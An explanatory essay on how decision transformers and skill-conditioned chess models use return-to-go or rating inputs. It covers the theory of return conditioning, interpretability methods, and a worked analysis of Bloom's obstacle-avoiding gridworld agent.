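# How Return-to-Go and Player Skill Are Used Inside Sequence-Model Agents

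## What return-to-go and skill conditioning are, and how researchers look inside

Sequence-model agents are neural networks that choose actions by predicting what comes next in a record of behaviour. The record might contain attempts at a video game or many human chess games, and it usually mixes good play with bad. A network that only imitated the record would reproduce that mixture. Many of these agents therefore also take a signal that specifies how well to play, such as a number of points to earn or the rating of the player to imitate. The same trained network can then play well or badly depending on the signal. Since 2023, a few researchers have studied the internals of such networks to see how they represent the signal and how it influences the chosen action.

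### Learning from recorded episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and repeats this until the episode ends. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Usually the agent improves its policy by trying actions in its environment, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Standard offline methods learn to estimate how much reward will follow each action, working backwards from later states to earlier ones, and favour the actions with high estimates.

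*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) did not use those estimates. It used a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, but gave it episodes instead of text. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. In 2019, work on "upside-down" reinforcement learning had already trained policies to aim for a target return. The newer idea was to treat the whole episode as a sequence to predict.

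The quantity that makes this work is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the present step t to the last step T:

R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

Researchers label each step with its return-to-go after the episode ends, when all the rewards are known. If a four-step episode brought rewards of 0, 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 5, 3 and 3. Labelling in hindsight also makes poor episodes useful, because the model can use them to learn which actions lead to low returns.

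Each time step becomes three tokens, in the order return-to-go, state, action. The return-to-go is a single number, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the return token. The network takes the last K steps, or 3K tokens, as input, and at each state token it predicts the action that the recorded agent took. Each position can use only its own token and earlier ones, so the prediction can draw on the current return-to-go and state but not on the action being predicted.

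At test time there are no recorded future rewards to add up, so the user supplies the return-to-go, called the commanded return. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just received and feeds in the remainder. For example, a command of 5 becomes 3 once the agent has earned 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, describes this as closed-loop control because the network follows no fixed plan and gets an updated target at each step. The subtraction can cause a problem when the agent misses a reward. If it misses the reward of 2, the command stays at 5 with fewer steps left to earn it, and perhaps no recorded episode earned 5 from there.

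Chen and colleagues tested the return token on a task in which the agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third before it gets any reward. The training data were 1,000 episodes of random actions. Plain imitation without a return token succeeded 1.4% of the time, about as well as acting at random. The decision transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time when given a return token for success. But imitation trained on only the successful episodes reached 69.9%, which suggests that on this task the return token mostly served to pick out which part of the data to copy.

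In some tasks, conditioning on return did more than filter the data. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the available data, the decision transformer scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100. Imitating the best tenth of the data scored 28.5, and imitating all of it scored 138.9. Discarding most of such a small dataset hurts performance, while the conditioned network could still learn from episodes unlike the one the user asked for.

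### What an ideal model would compute

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this kind of training would converge to with unlimited data and a network able to fit anything. The answer is a conditional probability, and Bayes' rule splits it into parts. For action a, state s and commanded return R:

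p(a | s, R) = p(a | s) × p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

The first factor is how often the recorded agents took that action in that state. The second is how often an episode went on to earn exactly R after that action, which also depends on what those agents did next, including their mistakes. The denominator is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to one.

In an invented one-step example with two actions, the recorded agents chose A 70% of the time and B 30%. A earns 1 with probability 0.2 and B earns 1 with probability 0.9; otherwise the reward is 0.

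| Commanded return | A: habit × chance of that return | B: habit × chance of that return | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | B, about 66% |
| 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | A, about 95% |
| 2 | 0.7 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0/0 |

An agent commanded to earn 1 copies the actions that the recorded agents took when they earned 1. Some of those were lucky choices of A, so the agent doesn't always choose the best action. An agent following the first row would earn 0.66 on average, which is more than plain imitation would earn (0.41) but well below the average from always choosing B (0.9). When chance affects the return, even a perfectly trained model can fail to earn the return it was commanded to earn, and a calibration curve, which plots the return achieved against the return commanded, need not follow the diagonal.

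Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task where the gap is larger. A safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles also sometimes pays 1, but it loses 2.5 on average. Of the recorded episodes that earned 1, a third came from that gamble, so a model commanded to earn 1 chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because the model already reproduces the data correctly. Changing the command does not always help either. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the good action is rare in the data and the bad one is common, and even with the best available command the model chooses each half the time.

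When each action has a fixed consequence, luck doesn't affect the return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that in such an environment, the ideal model acts optimally if the data contain the best achievable return and the user commands it. This probably explains some of the good early results, because the usual benchmarks of Atari games and simulated locomotion are deterministic or close to it, as Paster and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that commanded and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they plotted, and nearly equal on several.

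The last row of the table has a different problem because no episode earned 2, so the formula divides zero by zero. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) note in passing in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expression is undefined where the return has zero density. The same is true for a target of 0.5, which is within the range of the data but which no episode earned. A trained network will still output probabilities for such a target, but the data don't determine them.

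### Supplied and inferred conditioning

The early work on the internals of these agents used MiniGrid, a software package of small grid worlds where an agent can turn, step forward, pick up and drop objects, and open doors with keys. Most of its tasks give rewards only rarely, and the agent often sees just a seven-by-seven patch of its surroundings. If the only reward comes at the very end, nothing is subtracted from the return token before then, so it keeps the same value throughout the episode and acts as a fixed instruction.

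A rating can play the same part in chess. The Elo rating is the standard measure of a chess player's strength. It is calculated from results against other rated players, and stronger players have higher ratings. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a transformer trained to predict the move that a human of a given strength would make, including blunders. Its input is a single board position plus two rating categories, one for the player to move and one for the opponent. There are 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. This is supplied conditioning, as with the return token, because someone outside the network sets the value.

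A return-to-go describes how the rest of the episode turned out, including any luck, whereas a rating describes the player and not how a particular game will end. The gambling problem therefore doesn't carry over directly, because commanding a high rating does not select for games that went well by luck.

Other models receive no such input. Chess-GPT, a language model trained on game transcripts, sees only the moves so far. If strong and weak players move differently, the earlier moves are evidence about who is playing, and a model that predicts well should take account of it. In idealised form, with k standing for a level of skill:

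p(next move | moves so far) = sum over k of p(k | moves so far) × p(next move | position, k)

Suppose that in some position strong players find the best move 90% of the time and weak players 40%. If the game so far makes it 80% likely that the player is strong, a model should give the best move a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. If an earlier blunder lowers the chance that the player is strong to 20%, the best move's probability falls to 50%. The model needs no instruction to play worse, because predicting accurately means expecting weaker moves after a blunder. A trained network might keep an internal estimate of skill or reach similar predictions some other way, and researchers can only tell which by examining its activations.

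The two are not perfectly distinct. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) describes an agent that picks its own target. The network predicts a distribution over returns, and the procedure reweights that distribution towards high values, samples a return, and conditions the action on it. A decision transformer with a long context also receives both sorts of evidence at once. Its return token may specify a high score while the last twenty actions look like those of an agent that never gets one.

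Supplied conditioning is much more convenient for experimenters. Jiao and colleagues can change only the rating, keeping the board and weights fixed, and attribute any difference in the chosen move to that change. When the network infers skill instead, changing the player's apparent strength means changing the moves, which usually changes the position too, so the researcher has to find the skill estimate inside the network and alter it there.

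### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. The stream starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer adds its output. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can separate out what each component added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based a method for analyzing transformers on this property in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

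Attention heads, the first of two main kinds of component, move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every position it can attend to, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to mix information from these positions and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues split this process into two circuits. The QK (query and key) circuit determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV (output and value) circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, and so how that token affects the prediction. This split matters for any claim about attention to the return token, because a head can put most of its weight on that token and still write something that barely affects the action.

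The other components are MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), small networks that transform the vector at each position separately. They can combine signals in ways that a plain sum can't, for example by responding only when there is an obstacle ahead and the commanded return is high.

A decision transformer predicts the action from the state token, but the return is on a separate token. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom (2023) points out that in a one-layer gridworld agent, the return can influence the action only if an attention head moves information from the return token to the state token. Maia-2 instead uses rating vectors to modify the attention queries in each block, which lets the network process the same board differently at different ratings.

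A final linear map turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score per action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little. Bloom therefore works with differences, such as the logit for "forward" minus the logit for "right". Each difference corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, called a preference direction. The dot product of a component's output with this direction measures how far the component pushes towards one action over the other. Bloom removed the network's normalisation layers so that these contributions would add up exactly. In ordinary transformers the sum is only approximate.

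Logit differences also connect the machinery to the ideal calculation. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two actions, and in logarithms Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log odds of B over A = log [p(B | s) / p(A | s)] + log [p(R | s, B) / p(R | s, A)]

The first term is habit, which does not depend on the command. In the invented example it is −0.85, a preference for A. The second term is +1.50 when the command is 1 and −2.08 when it is 0, for totals of about +0.66 and −2.93. An ideal network's output would therefore swing by about 3.6 logits between the two commands. A trained network may not keep the two terms in separate components, but a researcher can still look for whatever produces the swing.

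### What each kind of experiment can establish

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations. If it does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. A probe trained to read the commanded return off the return token would succeed trivially, because the network's designers put the number there. Success at the state token would be more interesting, but later layers might still ignore that information, or the probe might be reading something correlated with the return, such as the agent's distance from the goal.

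There is good evidence that this worry matters in practice. In controlled synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not need it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments that erased a property from a language model's activations. High probe accuracy did not reliably predict a drop in the model's performance after the erasure. A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit the labels on its own. To check for this, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend training the same probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy with its accuracy on the real ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which other methods then have to test.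 That seems right for claims about how a network works, though a probe is enough if the aim is only to detect a property.

Those other methods intervene on the model. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then checks which behaviour disappears. If an agent without one head walks into obstacles it used to avoid, the intact agent was relying on that head in those situations. Using the average is usually less disruptive, since it removes what varies from case to case and keeps the component's constant contribution. A null result is weaker evidence, because another component may carry the same information or make up for the loss.

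Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network twice, on inputs that differ in one respect, and copies an activation from one run into the other. Return conditioning suits this method well because the two runs can share the same state and differ only in the commanded return. In the invented example, the two runs would differ by 3.6 logits. If copying one head's output from the "earn 1" run into the "earn 0" run shifts the second run by 3 logits, that head accounts for most of the difference.

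The direction of copying changes what the result means. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting an activation from the normal run into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting an altered activation into the normal run tests whether the original was necessary. If two heads each carry the full signal, either is sufficient but neither is necessary, so a researcher who only patched altered activations into the normal run would conclude that neither head mattered. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers find are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

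The choice of metric matters too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends logit differences, partly because they also reveal components that push against the behaviour. Probabilities exaggerate changes that happen when two actions are almost equally likely. With two actions, a shift of two logits raises a probability of 27% to 73%, but raises a probability of 0.7% only to 4.7%. A steady internal change can therefore look sudden when measured in probabilities, which is a problem when studying where an agent's behaviour switches.

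Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the network runs. A common method subtracts the average activation in one condition from the average in another, such as weak play from strong play, and adds a multiple of the difference. If play then improves, the direction can influence behaviour, which a probe can't show, but this doesn't prove that the network normally uses that direction to adjust its play. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use, and that a vector that works on some inputs may fail on others. The researcher also chooses the multiple, and a large one can push the activations well outside the range the network normally produces.

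## What an obstacle-avoiding agent does at each commanded return

In February 2023, Bloom analysed a gridworld agent that crosses a room full of moving obstacles, as a final project for ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. Paul Colognese suggested the subject and helped plan the study. Before looking inside the network, Bloom had to check that the commanded return changed what the agent did. If the agent played equally well at every command, the return token would have no effect to explain.

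### The task and its rewards

Dynamic Obstacles is one of the MiniGrid tasks. The room is a walled square grid with a green goal square that always sits in the corner, and balls that move at random on every step, whatever the agent does. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. According to Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the reference page for the task, an agent that reaches the goal earns

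reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

An agent earns 0 if it runs out of time. Hitting an obstacle earns −1 and ends the episode. The page mentions this penalty only for obstacles, but Bloom says it also applies to walls.

Under the formula, an episode returns −1, 0, or a value from 0.1 to just below 1. Reaching the goal on the last allowed step still earns 0.1, and no success earns a full 1 because every step reduces the reward. Bloom's recorded episodes lasted at most 300 steps. If 300 is also the maximum in the formula, each step subtracts 0.003, so an agent that reaches the goal after 33 steps earns about 0.90, after 67 steps about 0.80, and after 233 steps about 0.30.

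A command of 0.30 is therefore an odd instruction, because the agent has to stay alive for more than two thirds of the episode and then reach the goal at about step 233. The return token also doesn't show the agent's progress, since it stays fixed until the only reward arrives at the end.

### Episodes from an agent still in training

Bloom recorded the episodes while training an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error in small steps. The data therefore include the agent's early failures as well as its later successes. Ideally, Bloom would have sampled agents of chosen quality, but saving the training episodes was much quicker.

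The shortcut left the data with few episodes that ended in a low positive return, although many ended at −1, at 0 or with a high return. Such slow successes are probably rare because few agents are good enough to avoid every ball for 200 steps but not good enough to head for the goal.

One commenter on the post suggested training several agents of different strengths and mixing their episodes, so that the experimenter would know what was in the data. The commenter had similarly mixed a trained agent's episodes with random play on Frozen Lake, another small grid task. The resulting model reproduced the trained agent's actions when commanded to earn 1 and chose every action equally often when commanded to earn 0. Bloom agreed that this approach was better, but recorded a single trained agent at two levels of randomness for the follow-up study, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld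 Agent-Simulator* (2023).

Bloom trained decision transformers with zero, one or two layers, a residual stream of 32, 64 or 128 dimensions, two or four attention heads, and a context of one, three or nine timesteps. During training, Bloom tested the models on the task with a high commanded return. The model that seemed most reliable had one layer, two heads, 128 dimensions and a single timestep of context. At each step it receives the commanded return, the current view and the step number, and has no memory of earlier steps.

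This selection method favoured models that play well when told to, regardless of whether they could hit a middling target. Bloom also kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, hoping that weight decay, which penalises large weights, would push the network towards a more general and interpretable solution.

Early versions of the agent avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. Bloom traced this to the network's input, which represents balls and goals with similar numbers. Sampling the final steps of episodes more often during training fixed the problem.

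### An S-shaped calibration curve

To test the model, Bloom ran 500 episodes at each of a range of commands and plotted the average return. The default range in the project's code, documented in *src.decision_transformer package*, is −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A shaded band covers 95% of the individual returns at each command, so it shows how much episodes varied rather than the uncertainty in the average.

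The return the agent achieved rose along an S-shaped curve as the commanded return increased. At a commanded return of −1, the agent reliably failed. At 0 it survived until time ran out without reaching the goal, though with some variation, and near 1 it reliably reached the goal. Between these points, the achieved return could be far from the commanded one. Bloom told a commenter that an agent commanded to earn 0.3 tended to earn closer to 0.8.

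Bloom admits that the model looks badly miscalibrated, but argues that it is good enough to study because it does what it should at commanded returns of −1, 0 and near 1. No recorded episode had a return between −1 and 0, so Bloom doesn't think those commands should count against the model. That seems right, since even an ideal model has no defined answer there. The same reasoning applies to commands between 0 and 0.1, because under the reward formula no episode can earn a return in that range.

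The agent's failure to match low positive returns is harder to excuse, because these returns are possible and appear in the data. Bloom points out that they are rare, and that to achieve one, the agent would have to reach the goal in a precise number of steps while randomly moving obstacles delay it.

Decision transformers don't always produce a curve like this. Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns matched commanded returns almost perfectly on tasks including Pong and two simulated locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker. In those tasks, rewards arrive during the episode, so the commanded return counts down as the agent earns them. Bloom's agent has only the step number to track its progress. This difference probably makes intermediate returns harder to hit, although neither study tested that.

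### Do the random obstacles excuse the miscalibration?

A commenter objected to Bloom's point about randomness, arguing that random obstacles might disrupt the timing of any one episode but the average could still be correct. For example, an agent might not reach the goal in exactly 14 steps, but it should be able to reach it in 10 to 18.

The reward formula supports the commenter. With a 300-step limit, reaching the goal in 10 steps earns 0.970 and in 18 steps 0.946. That difference of 0.024 is much smaller than the gap of about 0.5 at a command of 0.3. Randomness would also have the opposite effect, since an obstacle in the way delays the agent and lowers its return. This agent earned too much because it arrived too early.

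Bloom replied that the commenter might be right if the training data were infinite, since the model should then be unbiased, but that the actual data had so few low positive returns that the signal was probably weak. Bloom also suspected that finishing in the wrong number of steps adds far less to the training loss than getting success or failure wrong, so the network might not use much of its capacity for timing.

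This explanation fits how these models learn, because the training loss depends only on how well they predict the recorded actions. If slow successes made up 1% of the recorded steps, and treating them like fast successes added 0.5 to the loss on each of those steps, the average loss would rise by only 0.005. These numbers are hypothetical, and Bloom didn't measure the real ones. One could test the explanation by adding many slow successes to the training data and checking whether the curve straightens.

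I would be less confident than Bloom that infinite data would remove the bias.

Paster and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, a model of this kind can hit a target in every episode only if knowing that an episode hit the target reveals nothing about how the environment's chance events turned out. Dynamic Obstacles probably violates this condition, because the balls are more likely to have moved out of the way in an episode that went well. The theorem doesn't show that the average would miss the target, but their gambling task shows that averages can miss badly too.

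To fix this, they sorted episodes into groups whose membership doesn't depend on luck and labeled each episode with its group's average return. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, this raised the best average result from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) still lists relying on luck as a known limitation of return conditioning, and traces such failures to a mismatch between the outcome used to select successful episodes and the one used to judge the agent.

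The gap might also come from the step limit used in evaluation. An example training command in Bloom's project documentation, for a network of this size on an 8-by-8 grid, allows 1,000 steps per evaluation episode. An agent that reaches the goal at step 233 earns 0.30 if the formula's maximum is 300 steps, but 0.79 if it is 1,000. If the published curve used the longer limit, an agent with perfect timing would look badly miscalibrated. There is no evidence that it did, but the limit would be worth checking before looking for other explanations.

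### Three behaviours that depend on the command

For a closer look at the agent's behaviour, Bloom compared three commands, using 0.90 for success because a return of 1 is impossible.

| Behaviour | Commanded −1 | Commanded 0 | Commanded 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

Most of the table follows from the rewards. An agent that should earn −1 must not reach the goal, because reaching it gives a positive return, and an agent that should earn 0 must avoid everything. Another commenter asked whether the failing agent was roughly the successful one with a bias towards turning left. Bloom answered that it behaved in a qualitatively different way, as the table shows.

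Wall avoidance at −1 is the odd entry, because walking into a wall would earn −1 just as surely as walking into a ball, and would be easier since walls don't move. Bloom notes that the agent could have learned to walk into walls but apparently didn't.

The training data may explain why. A model commanded to earn −1 should copy what the recorded agents did in episodes that ended at −1. If the PPO agent learned early to avoid walls but kept hitting balls for much longer, most of those episodes would show an agent that avoids walls and then hits a ball, though Bloom doesn't report how many collisions were of each kind. Bloom's own explanation, which is compatible with this one, is that the input's numerical encoding of objects leads the network to avoid walls much more strongly than balls.

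The agent also has habits that don't seem to serve any particular command, such as moving clockwise around the grid. Bloom thinks the PPO agent happened to succeed by going clockwise, and that this route then dominated the recorded episodes. Bloom later repeated the study with a better input encoding and got mostly similar results that were somewhat easier to interpret.

### Where obstacle avoidance begins

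Bloom gives two accounts of the commanded return at which the agent starts to avoid obstacles. In both the table and the summary of the attention head involved, Bloom puts it at 0. But when describing what happens without that head, Bloom writes that the intact agent refuses to walk into obstacles at commands above roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The post does not explain the difference.

The agent could survive at a commanded return of 0 without tending to avoid obstacles. As Bloom describes the task, an agent is penalized for walking into something, so one that spent 300 steps turning on the spot would survive. Alternatively, the agent might avoid most obstacles at 0 but still walk into some until the command reaches 0.2 or 0.3. That would fit the variation Bloom saw at 0 and make both statements roughly true.

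The calibration curve can't decide between these possibilities, because each point on it combines three outcomes:

average return = (chance of success × average return when successful) − chance of collision

An average return of 0 could come from an agent that always runs out of time, or from one that succeeds half the time with a return of 0.9, collides 45% of the time and runs out of time in the remaining 5%. The band of individual returns helps distinguish them, since it would be narrow for the first agent and stretch from −1 to 0.9 for the second.

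The steepness of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose that an agent meets ten balls in an episode and each time either steps forward into the ball or turns away. As the command rises in equal steps, let the logit for "forward" minus the logit for "turn" fall steadily:

| Logit difference | Chance of hitting each ball | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| −2 | 12% | 28% |
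| −4 | 1.8% | 83% |
| −6 | 0.25% | 98% |

Survival jumps from 28% to 83% in a single step, although the preference inside the network changes by the same amount at every step. Conversely, if the network switches abruptly but at a different command in each position, averaging over many positions produces a gentle slope. The S-shape therefore shows that the command affects the outcome, and roughly over what range, but not whether the change inside the network is gradual or sudden.

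A more direct test would hold one position fixed, with a ball in front of the agent, and record the logit difference between "forward" and "right" as the commanded return varies. Bloom's interactive app has a tool for this kind of scan. The test suits this model especially well because the model sees only one timestep, so there is no history to control for. A straight line would mean the command shifts the preference gradually, while a sharp bend near 0.2 or 0.3 would suggest some component starts to behave differently there.

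## How the return token changes the obstacle-avoiding agent's action

Bloom's agent computes its action from the state token, which initially has no information about the commanded return. A new command can therefore change the action only through the two attention heads and the MLP, which processes what the heads write to the state token.

A head can pass on the command in two ways. It can write information from the return token into the state token, or it can divide its attention differently depending on the command. The head has only two tokens to attend to, so any attention the return token loses goes to the state token. The head then writes more information about what is in view and less about the return.

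### Adding up the contributions

The final vector at the state token is a sum, so the agent's preference for stepping forward over turning right is a sum too:

forward − right = state token + Head 0 + Head 1 + MLP

Each term on the right is the dot product of one component's output with the preference direction. Elhage and colleagues call the first term the direct path, because the token's initial vector reaches the output without passing through a head or an MLP. In this agent, the first term is the same at every commanded return, while the other three can vary.

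Bloom removed layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by an amount that depends on all its entries and so would have made each component's effect depend on the other components' outputs. Chen and colleagues had also applied it at the start, to the tokens after the linear embeddings.

That early normalisation matters especially for the return token, which is essentially one learned vector multiplied by the commanded return. Normalisation removes differences in length, so commands of 0.3 and 0.9 would produce identical tokens if nothing else went into them. In the original design, other terms, such as an embedding of the time step, keep the two tokens distinct. In Bloom's version, the return's part of the token grows in proportion to the command.

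A head's own term in the sum can understate its influence on the action, because the MLP's term also depends on the heads' outputs. Comparing forward with right also leaves out the third action, turning left, but this probably loses little because Bloom found that the logits for left and right rise and fall together.

### What the return embedding pushes towards

Bloom took the dot product of the return embedding with two preference directions and got about 1.13 for forward over right and about −0.16 for right over left. The embedding therefore points towards going forward and has little to do with which way to turn.

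The return token's embedding scales with the commanded return, so its forward-over-right projection is about 1.02 for a command of 0.9, zero for 0, and −1.13 for −1, which favours turning right. If a head added the 0.9 token, unchanged, to the state token, the odds of forward over right would rise by a factor of about 2.8.

But a head's OV circuit multiplies the token's vector by two learned matrices before the head adds it, and the result could point more strongly towards forward, hardly towards it at all, or the opposite way. The figure of 1.13 is for the embedding before this transformation, and Bloom doesn't report the figure after it.

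Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a word made the model more likely to produce that word next. Copying helps a language model because words recur in a text. The agent never outputs a return, so there is no similar reason to expect its heads to copy the return token. Still, training would be unlikely to align the embedding with an action by accident, and the projection suggests that the network uses this direction somehow.

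### How the object codes shaped the state token

The direct path from the state token contributed a lot to the agent's action, partly because of how MiniGrid describes the room. According to the Farama Foundation, MiniGrid represents each tile by three numbers, for the object, its colour and the state of a door. This room has no doors, so only the first two matter. The object codes are 1 for an empty tile, 2 for a wall, 6 for a ball and 8 for the goal. The colour codes are 0 for an empty tile, 1 for the green goal, 2 for the blue balls and 5 for the grey walls.

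Bloom fed these numbers straight into a linear layer, which multiplies each one by a learned weight vector. For the tile directly in front of the agent, the projection onto forward over right was 0.27 per unit of object code and −0.742 per unit of colour code. Bloom combined them in a rough calculation:

| Tile ahead | Object part | Colour part | Push towards forward over right |
|---|---|---|---|
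| Empty | 1 × 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 × 0.27 | 5 × −0.742 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 × 0.27 | 2 × −0.742 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 × 0.27 | 1 × −0.742 | 1.42 |

The direct path strongly discourages walking into walls, mildly encourages entering the goal, and has almost the same effect for a ball as for empty floor. This holds at every commanded return, which explains why the agent avoids walls even when the commanded return is −1.

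The codes are arbitrary labels, but a linear layer treats them as quantities. On the object channel, the ball's code is three quarters of the goal's, so any weight on that channel has three quarters as much effect for a ball as for a goal. This explains the early agents that avoided both.

The colour channel could partly solve this problem. With the object weight at 0.27, a colour weight below −0.81 would have made the ball's total negative while keeping the goal's positive, and the trained weight of −0.742 is close to that. But even then, because grey has such a high code, any pair of weights that favours the goal and discourages the ball must discourage walls at least 3.8 times as strongly as balls. That supports Bloom's view that the encoding is why the agent avoids walls so much more firmly than balls, at least for this one tile.

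However, the agent sees 49 tiles, and many of the others also have sizeable projections onto the preference direction. Bloom suspects that the network uses patterns across the view, such as where the walls are. Such patterns are reliable in the training data, where walls always adjoin other walls and the goal is always green and in a corner. A network that identified the goal by the surrounding corner would do just as well in training as one that identified the goal itself, but its weights would be much harder to interpret.

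A commenter asked how the state token could favour an action on its own. Bloom replied that some behaviour doesn't depend on the return, though one might have expected the state token to stay neutral until the network had taken the return into account. In one example, the agent had a wall on its left and a high commanded return, and the state token by itself strongly favoured going forward over turning right. Following the wall like this is part of the agent's clockwise habit.

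### Removing one component at a time

To find out which components produce which behaviour, Bloom ablated the two heads and the MLP separately, replacing each one's output with its average. Setting the output to zero gave similar results. Bloom illustrates the findings with three scenes, in each of which the intact agent almost never steps forward:

| Component ablated | What is ahead | Commanded return | Chance of stepping forward, before | After |
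|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Goal, approached from above | −1 | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | Obstacle | 0.9 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | Goal, approached from the left | −1 | about 0 | 0.88 |

The caption for the last scene labels the object an obstacle, but the surrounding text describes it as the goal. The text is probably right, because the agent avoids the object, and an agent given a target return of −1 doesn't avoid obstacles.

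Both ablations have large effects. Without Head 0, the agent turns right with probability 0.24 and left with 0.28, so it is twice as likely to move forward as to turn right, and the forward-minus-right logit difference is about 0.7. If the forward probability of "about 0" before ablation means less than 1%, and the two turns were equally likely, the difference was originally below −3.9, so ablating Head 0 raised it by at least 4.6 logits. The same reasoning gives a shift of at least 6.8 for Head 1. The return embedding's projection at a command of 0.9 is only about 1, so adding or removing it could not account for either change unless the OV circuit or the MLP amplified it several times.

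Some of the change comes through the MLP. When Bloom ablated either head, the MLP also pushed less against going forward. Bloom describes the MLP as amplifying the heads, which helps them overcome the strong forward push the state token usually gives when there is no wall ahead. Ablating a head therefore measures both its own contribution and the MLP's response to it.

Both heads seem only to hold the agent back. Head 0 keeps it out of the goal at commands of −1 and 0, but doesn't push it in at positive commands. Head 1 keeps it away from obstacles at commands of 0 and above, but doesn't push it into them at −1. In both cases, the state token pushes the agent forward, and the command determines whether the head counteracts that push.

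Avoiding the goal depends on Head 0 when the agent approaches from above and on the MLP when it approaches from the left, perhaps because the agent sees a different scene in each case. The goal is in the lower right corner, so an agent coming from above has the outer wall on its left, and one coming from the left has it on its right. The network receives each tile as a separate input, and nothing built into it makes it treat mirror images alike. The two approaches were also probably not equally common in the training data, since an agent circling clockwise would usually arrive from above. Bloom doesn't test either explanation.

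These ablations show that the agent relies on each component in the scene described, but not which component makes it act differently under two different return commands. Ablating Head 1 at 0.9 would have the same effect if Head 1 stopped the agent at every command and the MLP cancelled its effect at −1. Finding out which component is responsible requires examining what Head 1 does with the return.

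### How Head 1 stops the agent at an obstacle

Bloom's account starts with Head 1's QK circuit, where the weights linking the view of the tile ahead to the return token's key are −0.244 per unit of object code and −0.217 per unit of colour code. Both are negative, so an object in front of the agent lowers the return token's score and shifts attention to the state token.

When Head 1 attends to the state token, the tile ahead changes the forward logit by −0.864 per unit of object code and 0.168 per unit of colour code, according to the OV weights. A ball has a high object code, so one ahead of the agent lowers the forward logit. Head 1 also no longer attends to the return token, whose embedding points towards the forward action when the commanded return is positive. Both changes make the agent less likely to step forward, and the MLP amplifies their effect.

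Bloom gives the weights but doesn't work out the totals for each object. Combining them with the codes, in the same way as for the direct path, gives:

| Tile ahead | Effect on the return token's score, at a return of 1 | Effect on the forward logit if Head 1 reads only the state token |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

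The obstacle row supports Bloom's account. An effect of −4.85 would explain much of the shift of 6.8 logits or more that followed the ablation of Head 1, and the MLP would explain some of the rest. The comparison is loose because the OV figures cover only the forward logit. If Head 1 also lowered the logits for turning by the same amount, the probabilities would not change. The wall row also makes sense, because Head 1 hardly distinguishes a wall from an empty tile when it reads the state token, and the direct path already handles walls.

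On the figures in the goal row, Head 1 should hold the agent back from the goal even more strongly than from a ball, yet the agent enters the goal at a command of 0.9. The direct path favours the goal over a ball by only 1.28, too little to offset the difference of 1.89 in these figures. Something else must make up the rest, perhaps the tiles around the goal, which always include the same corner walls. Bloom notes that the OV circuit responds to the goal as well as to obstacles but doesn't explain why the agent still enters the goal.

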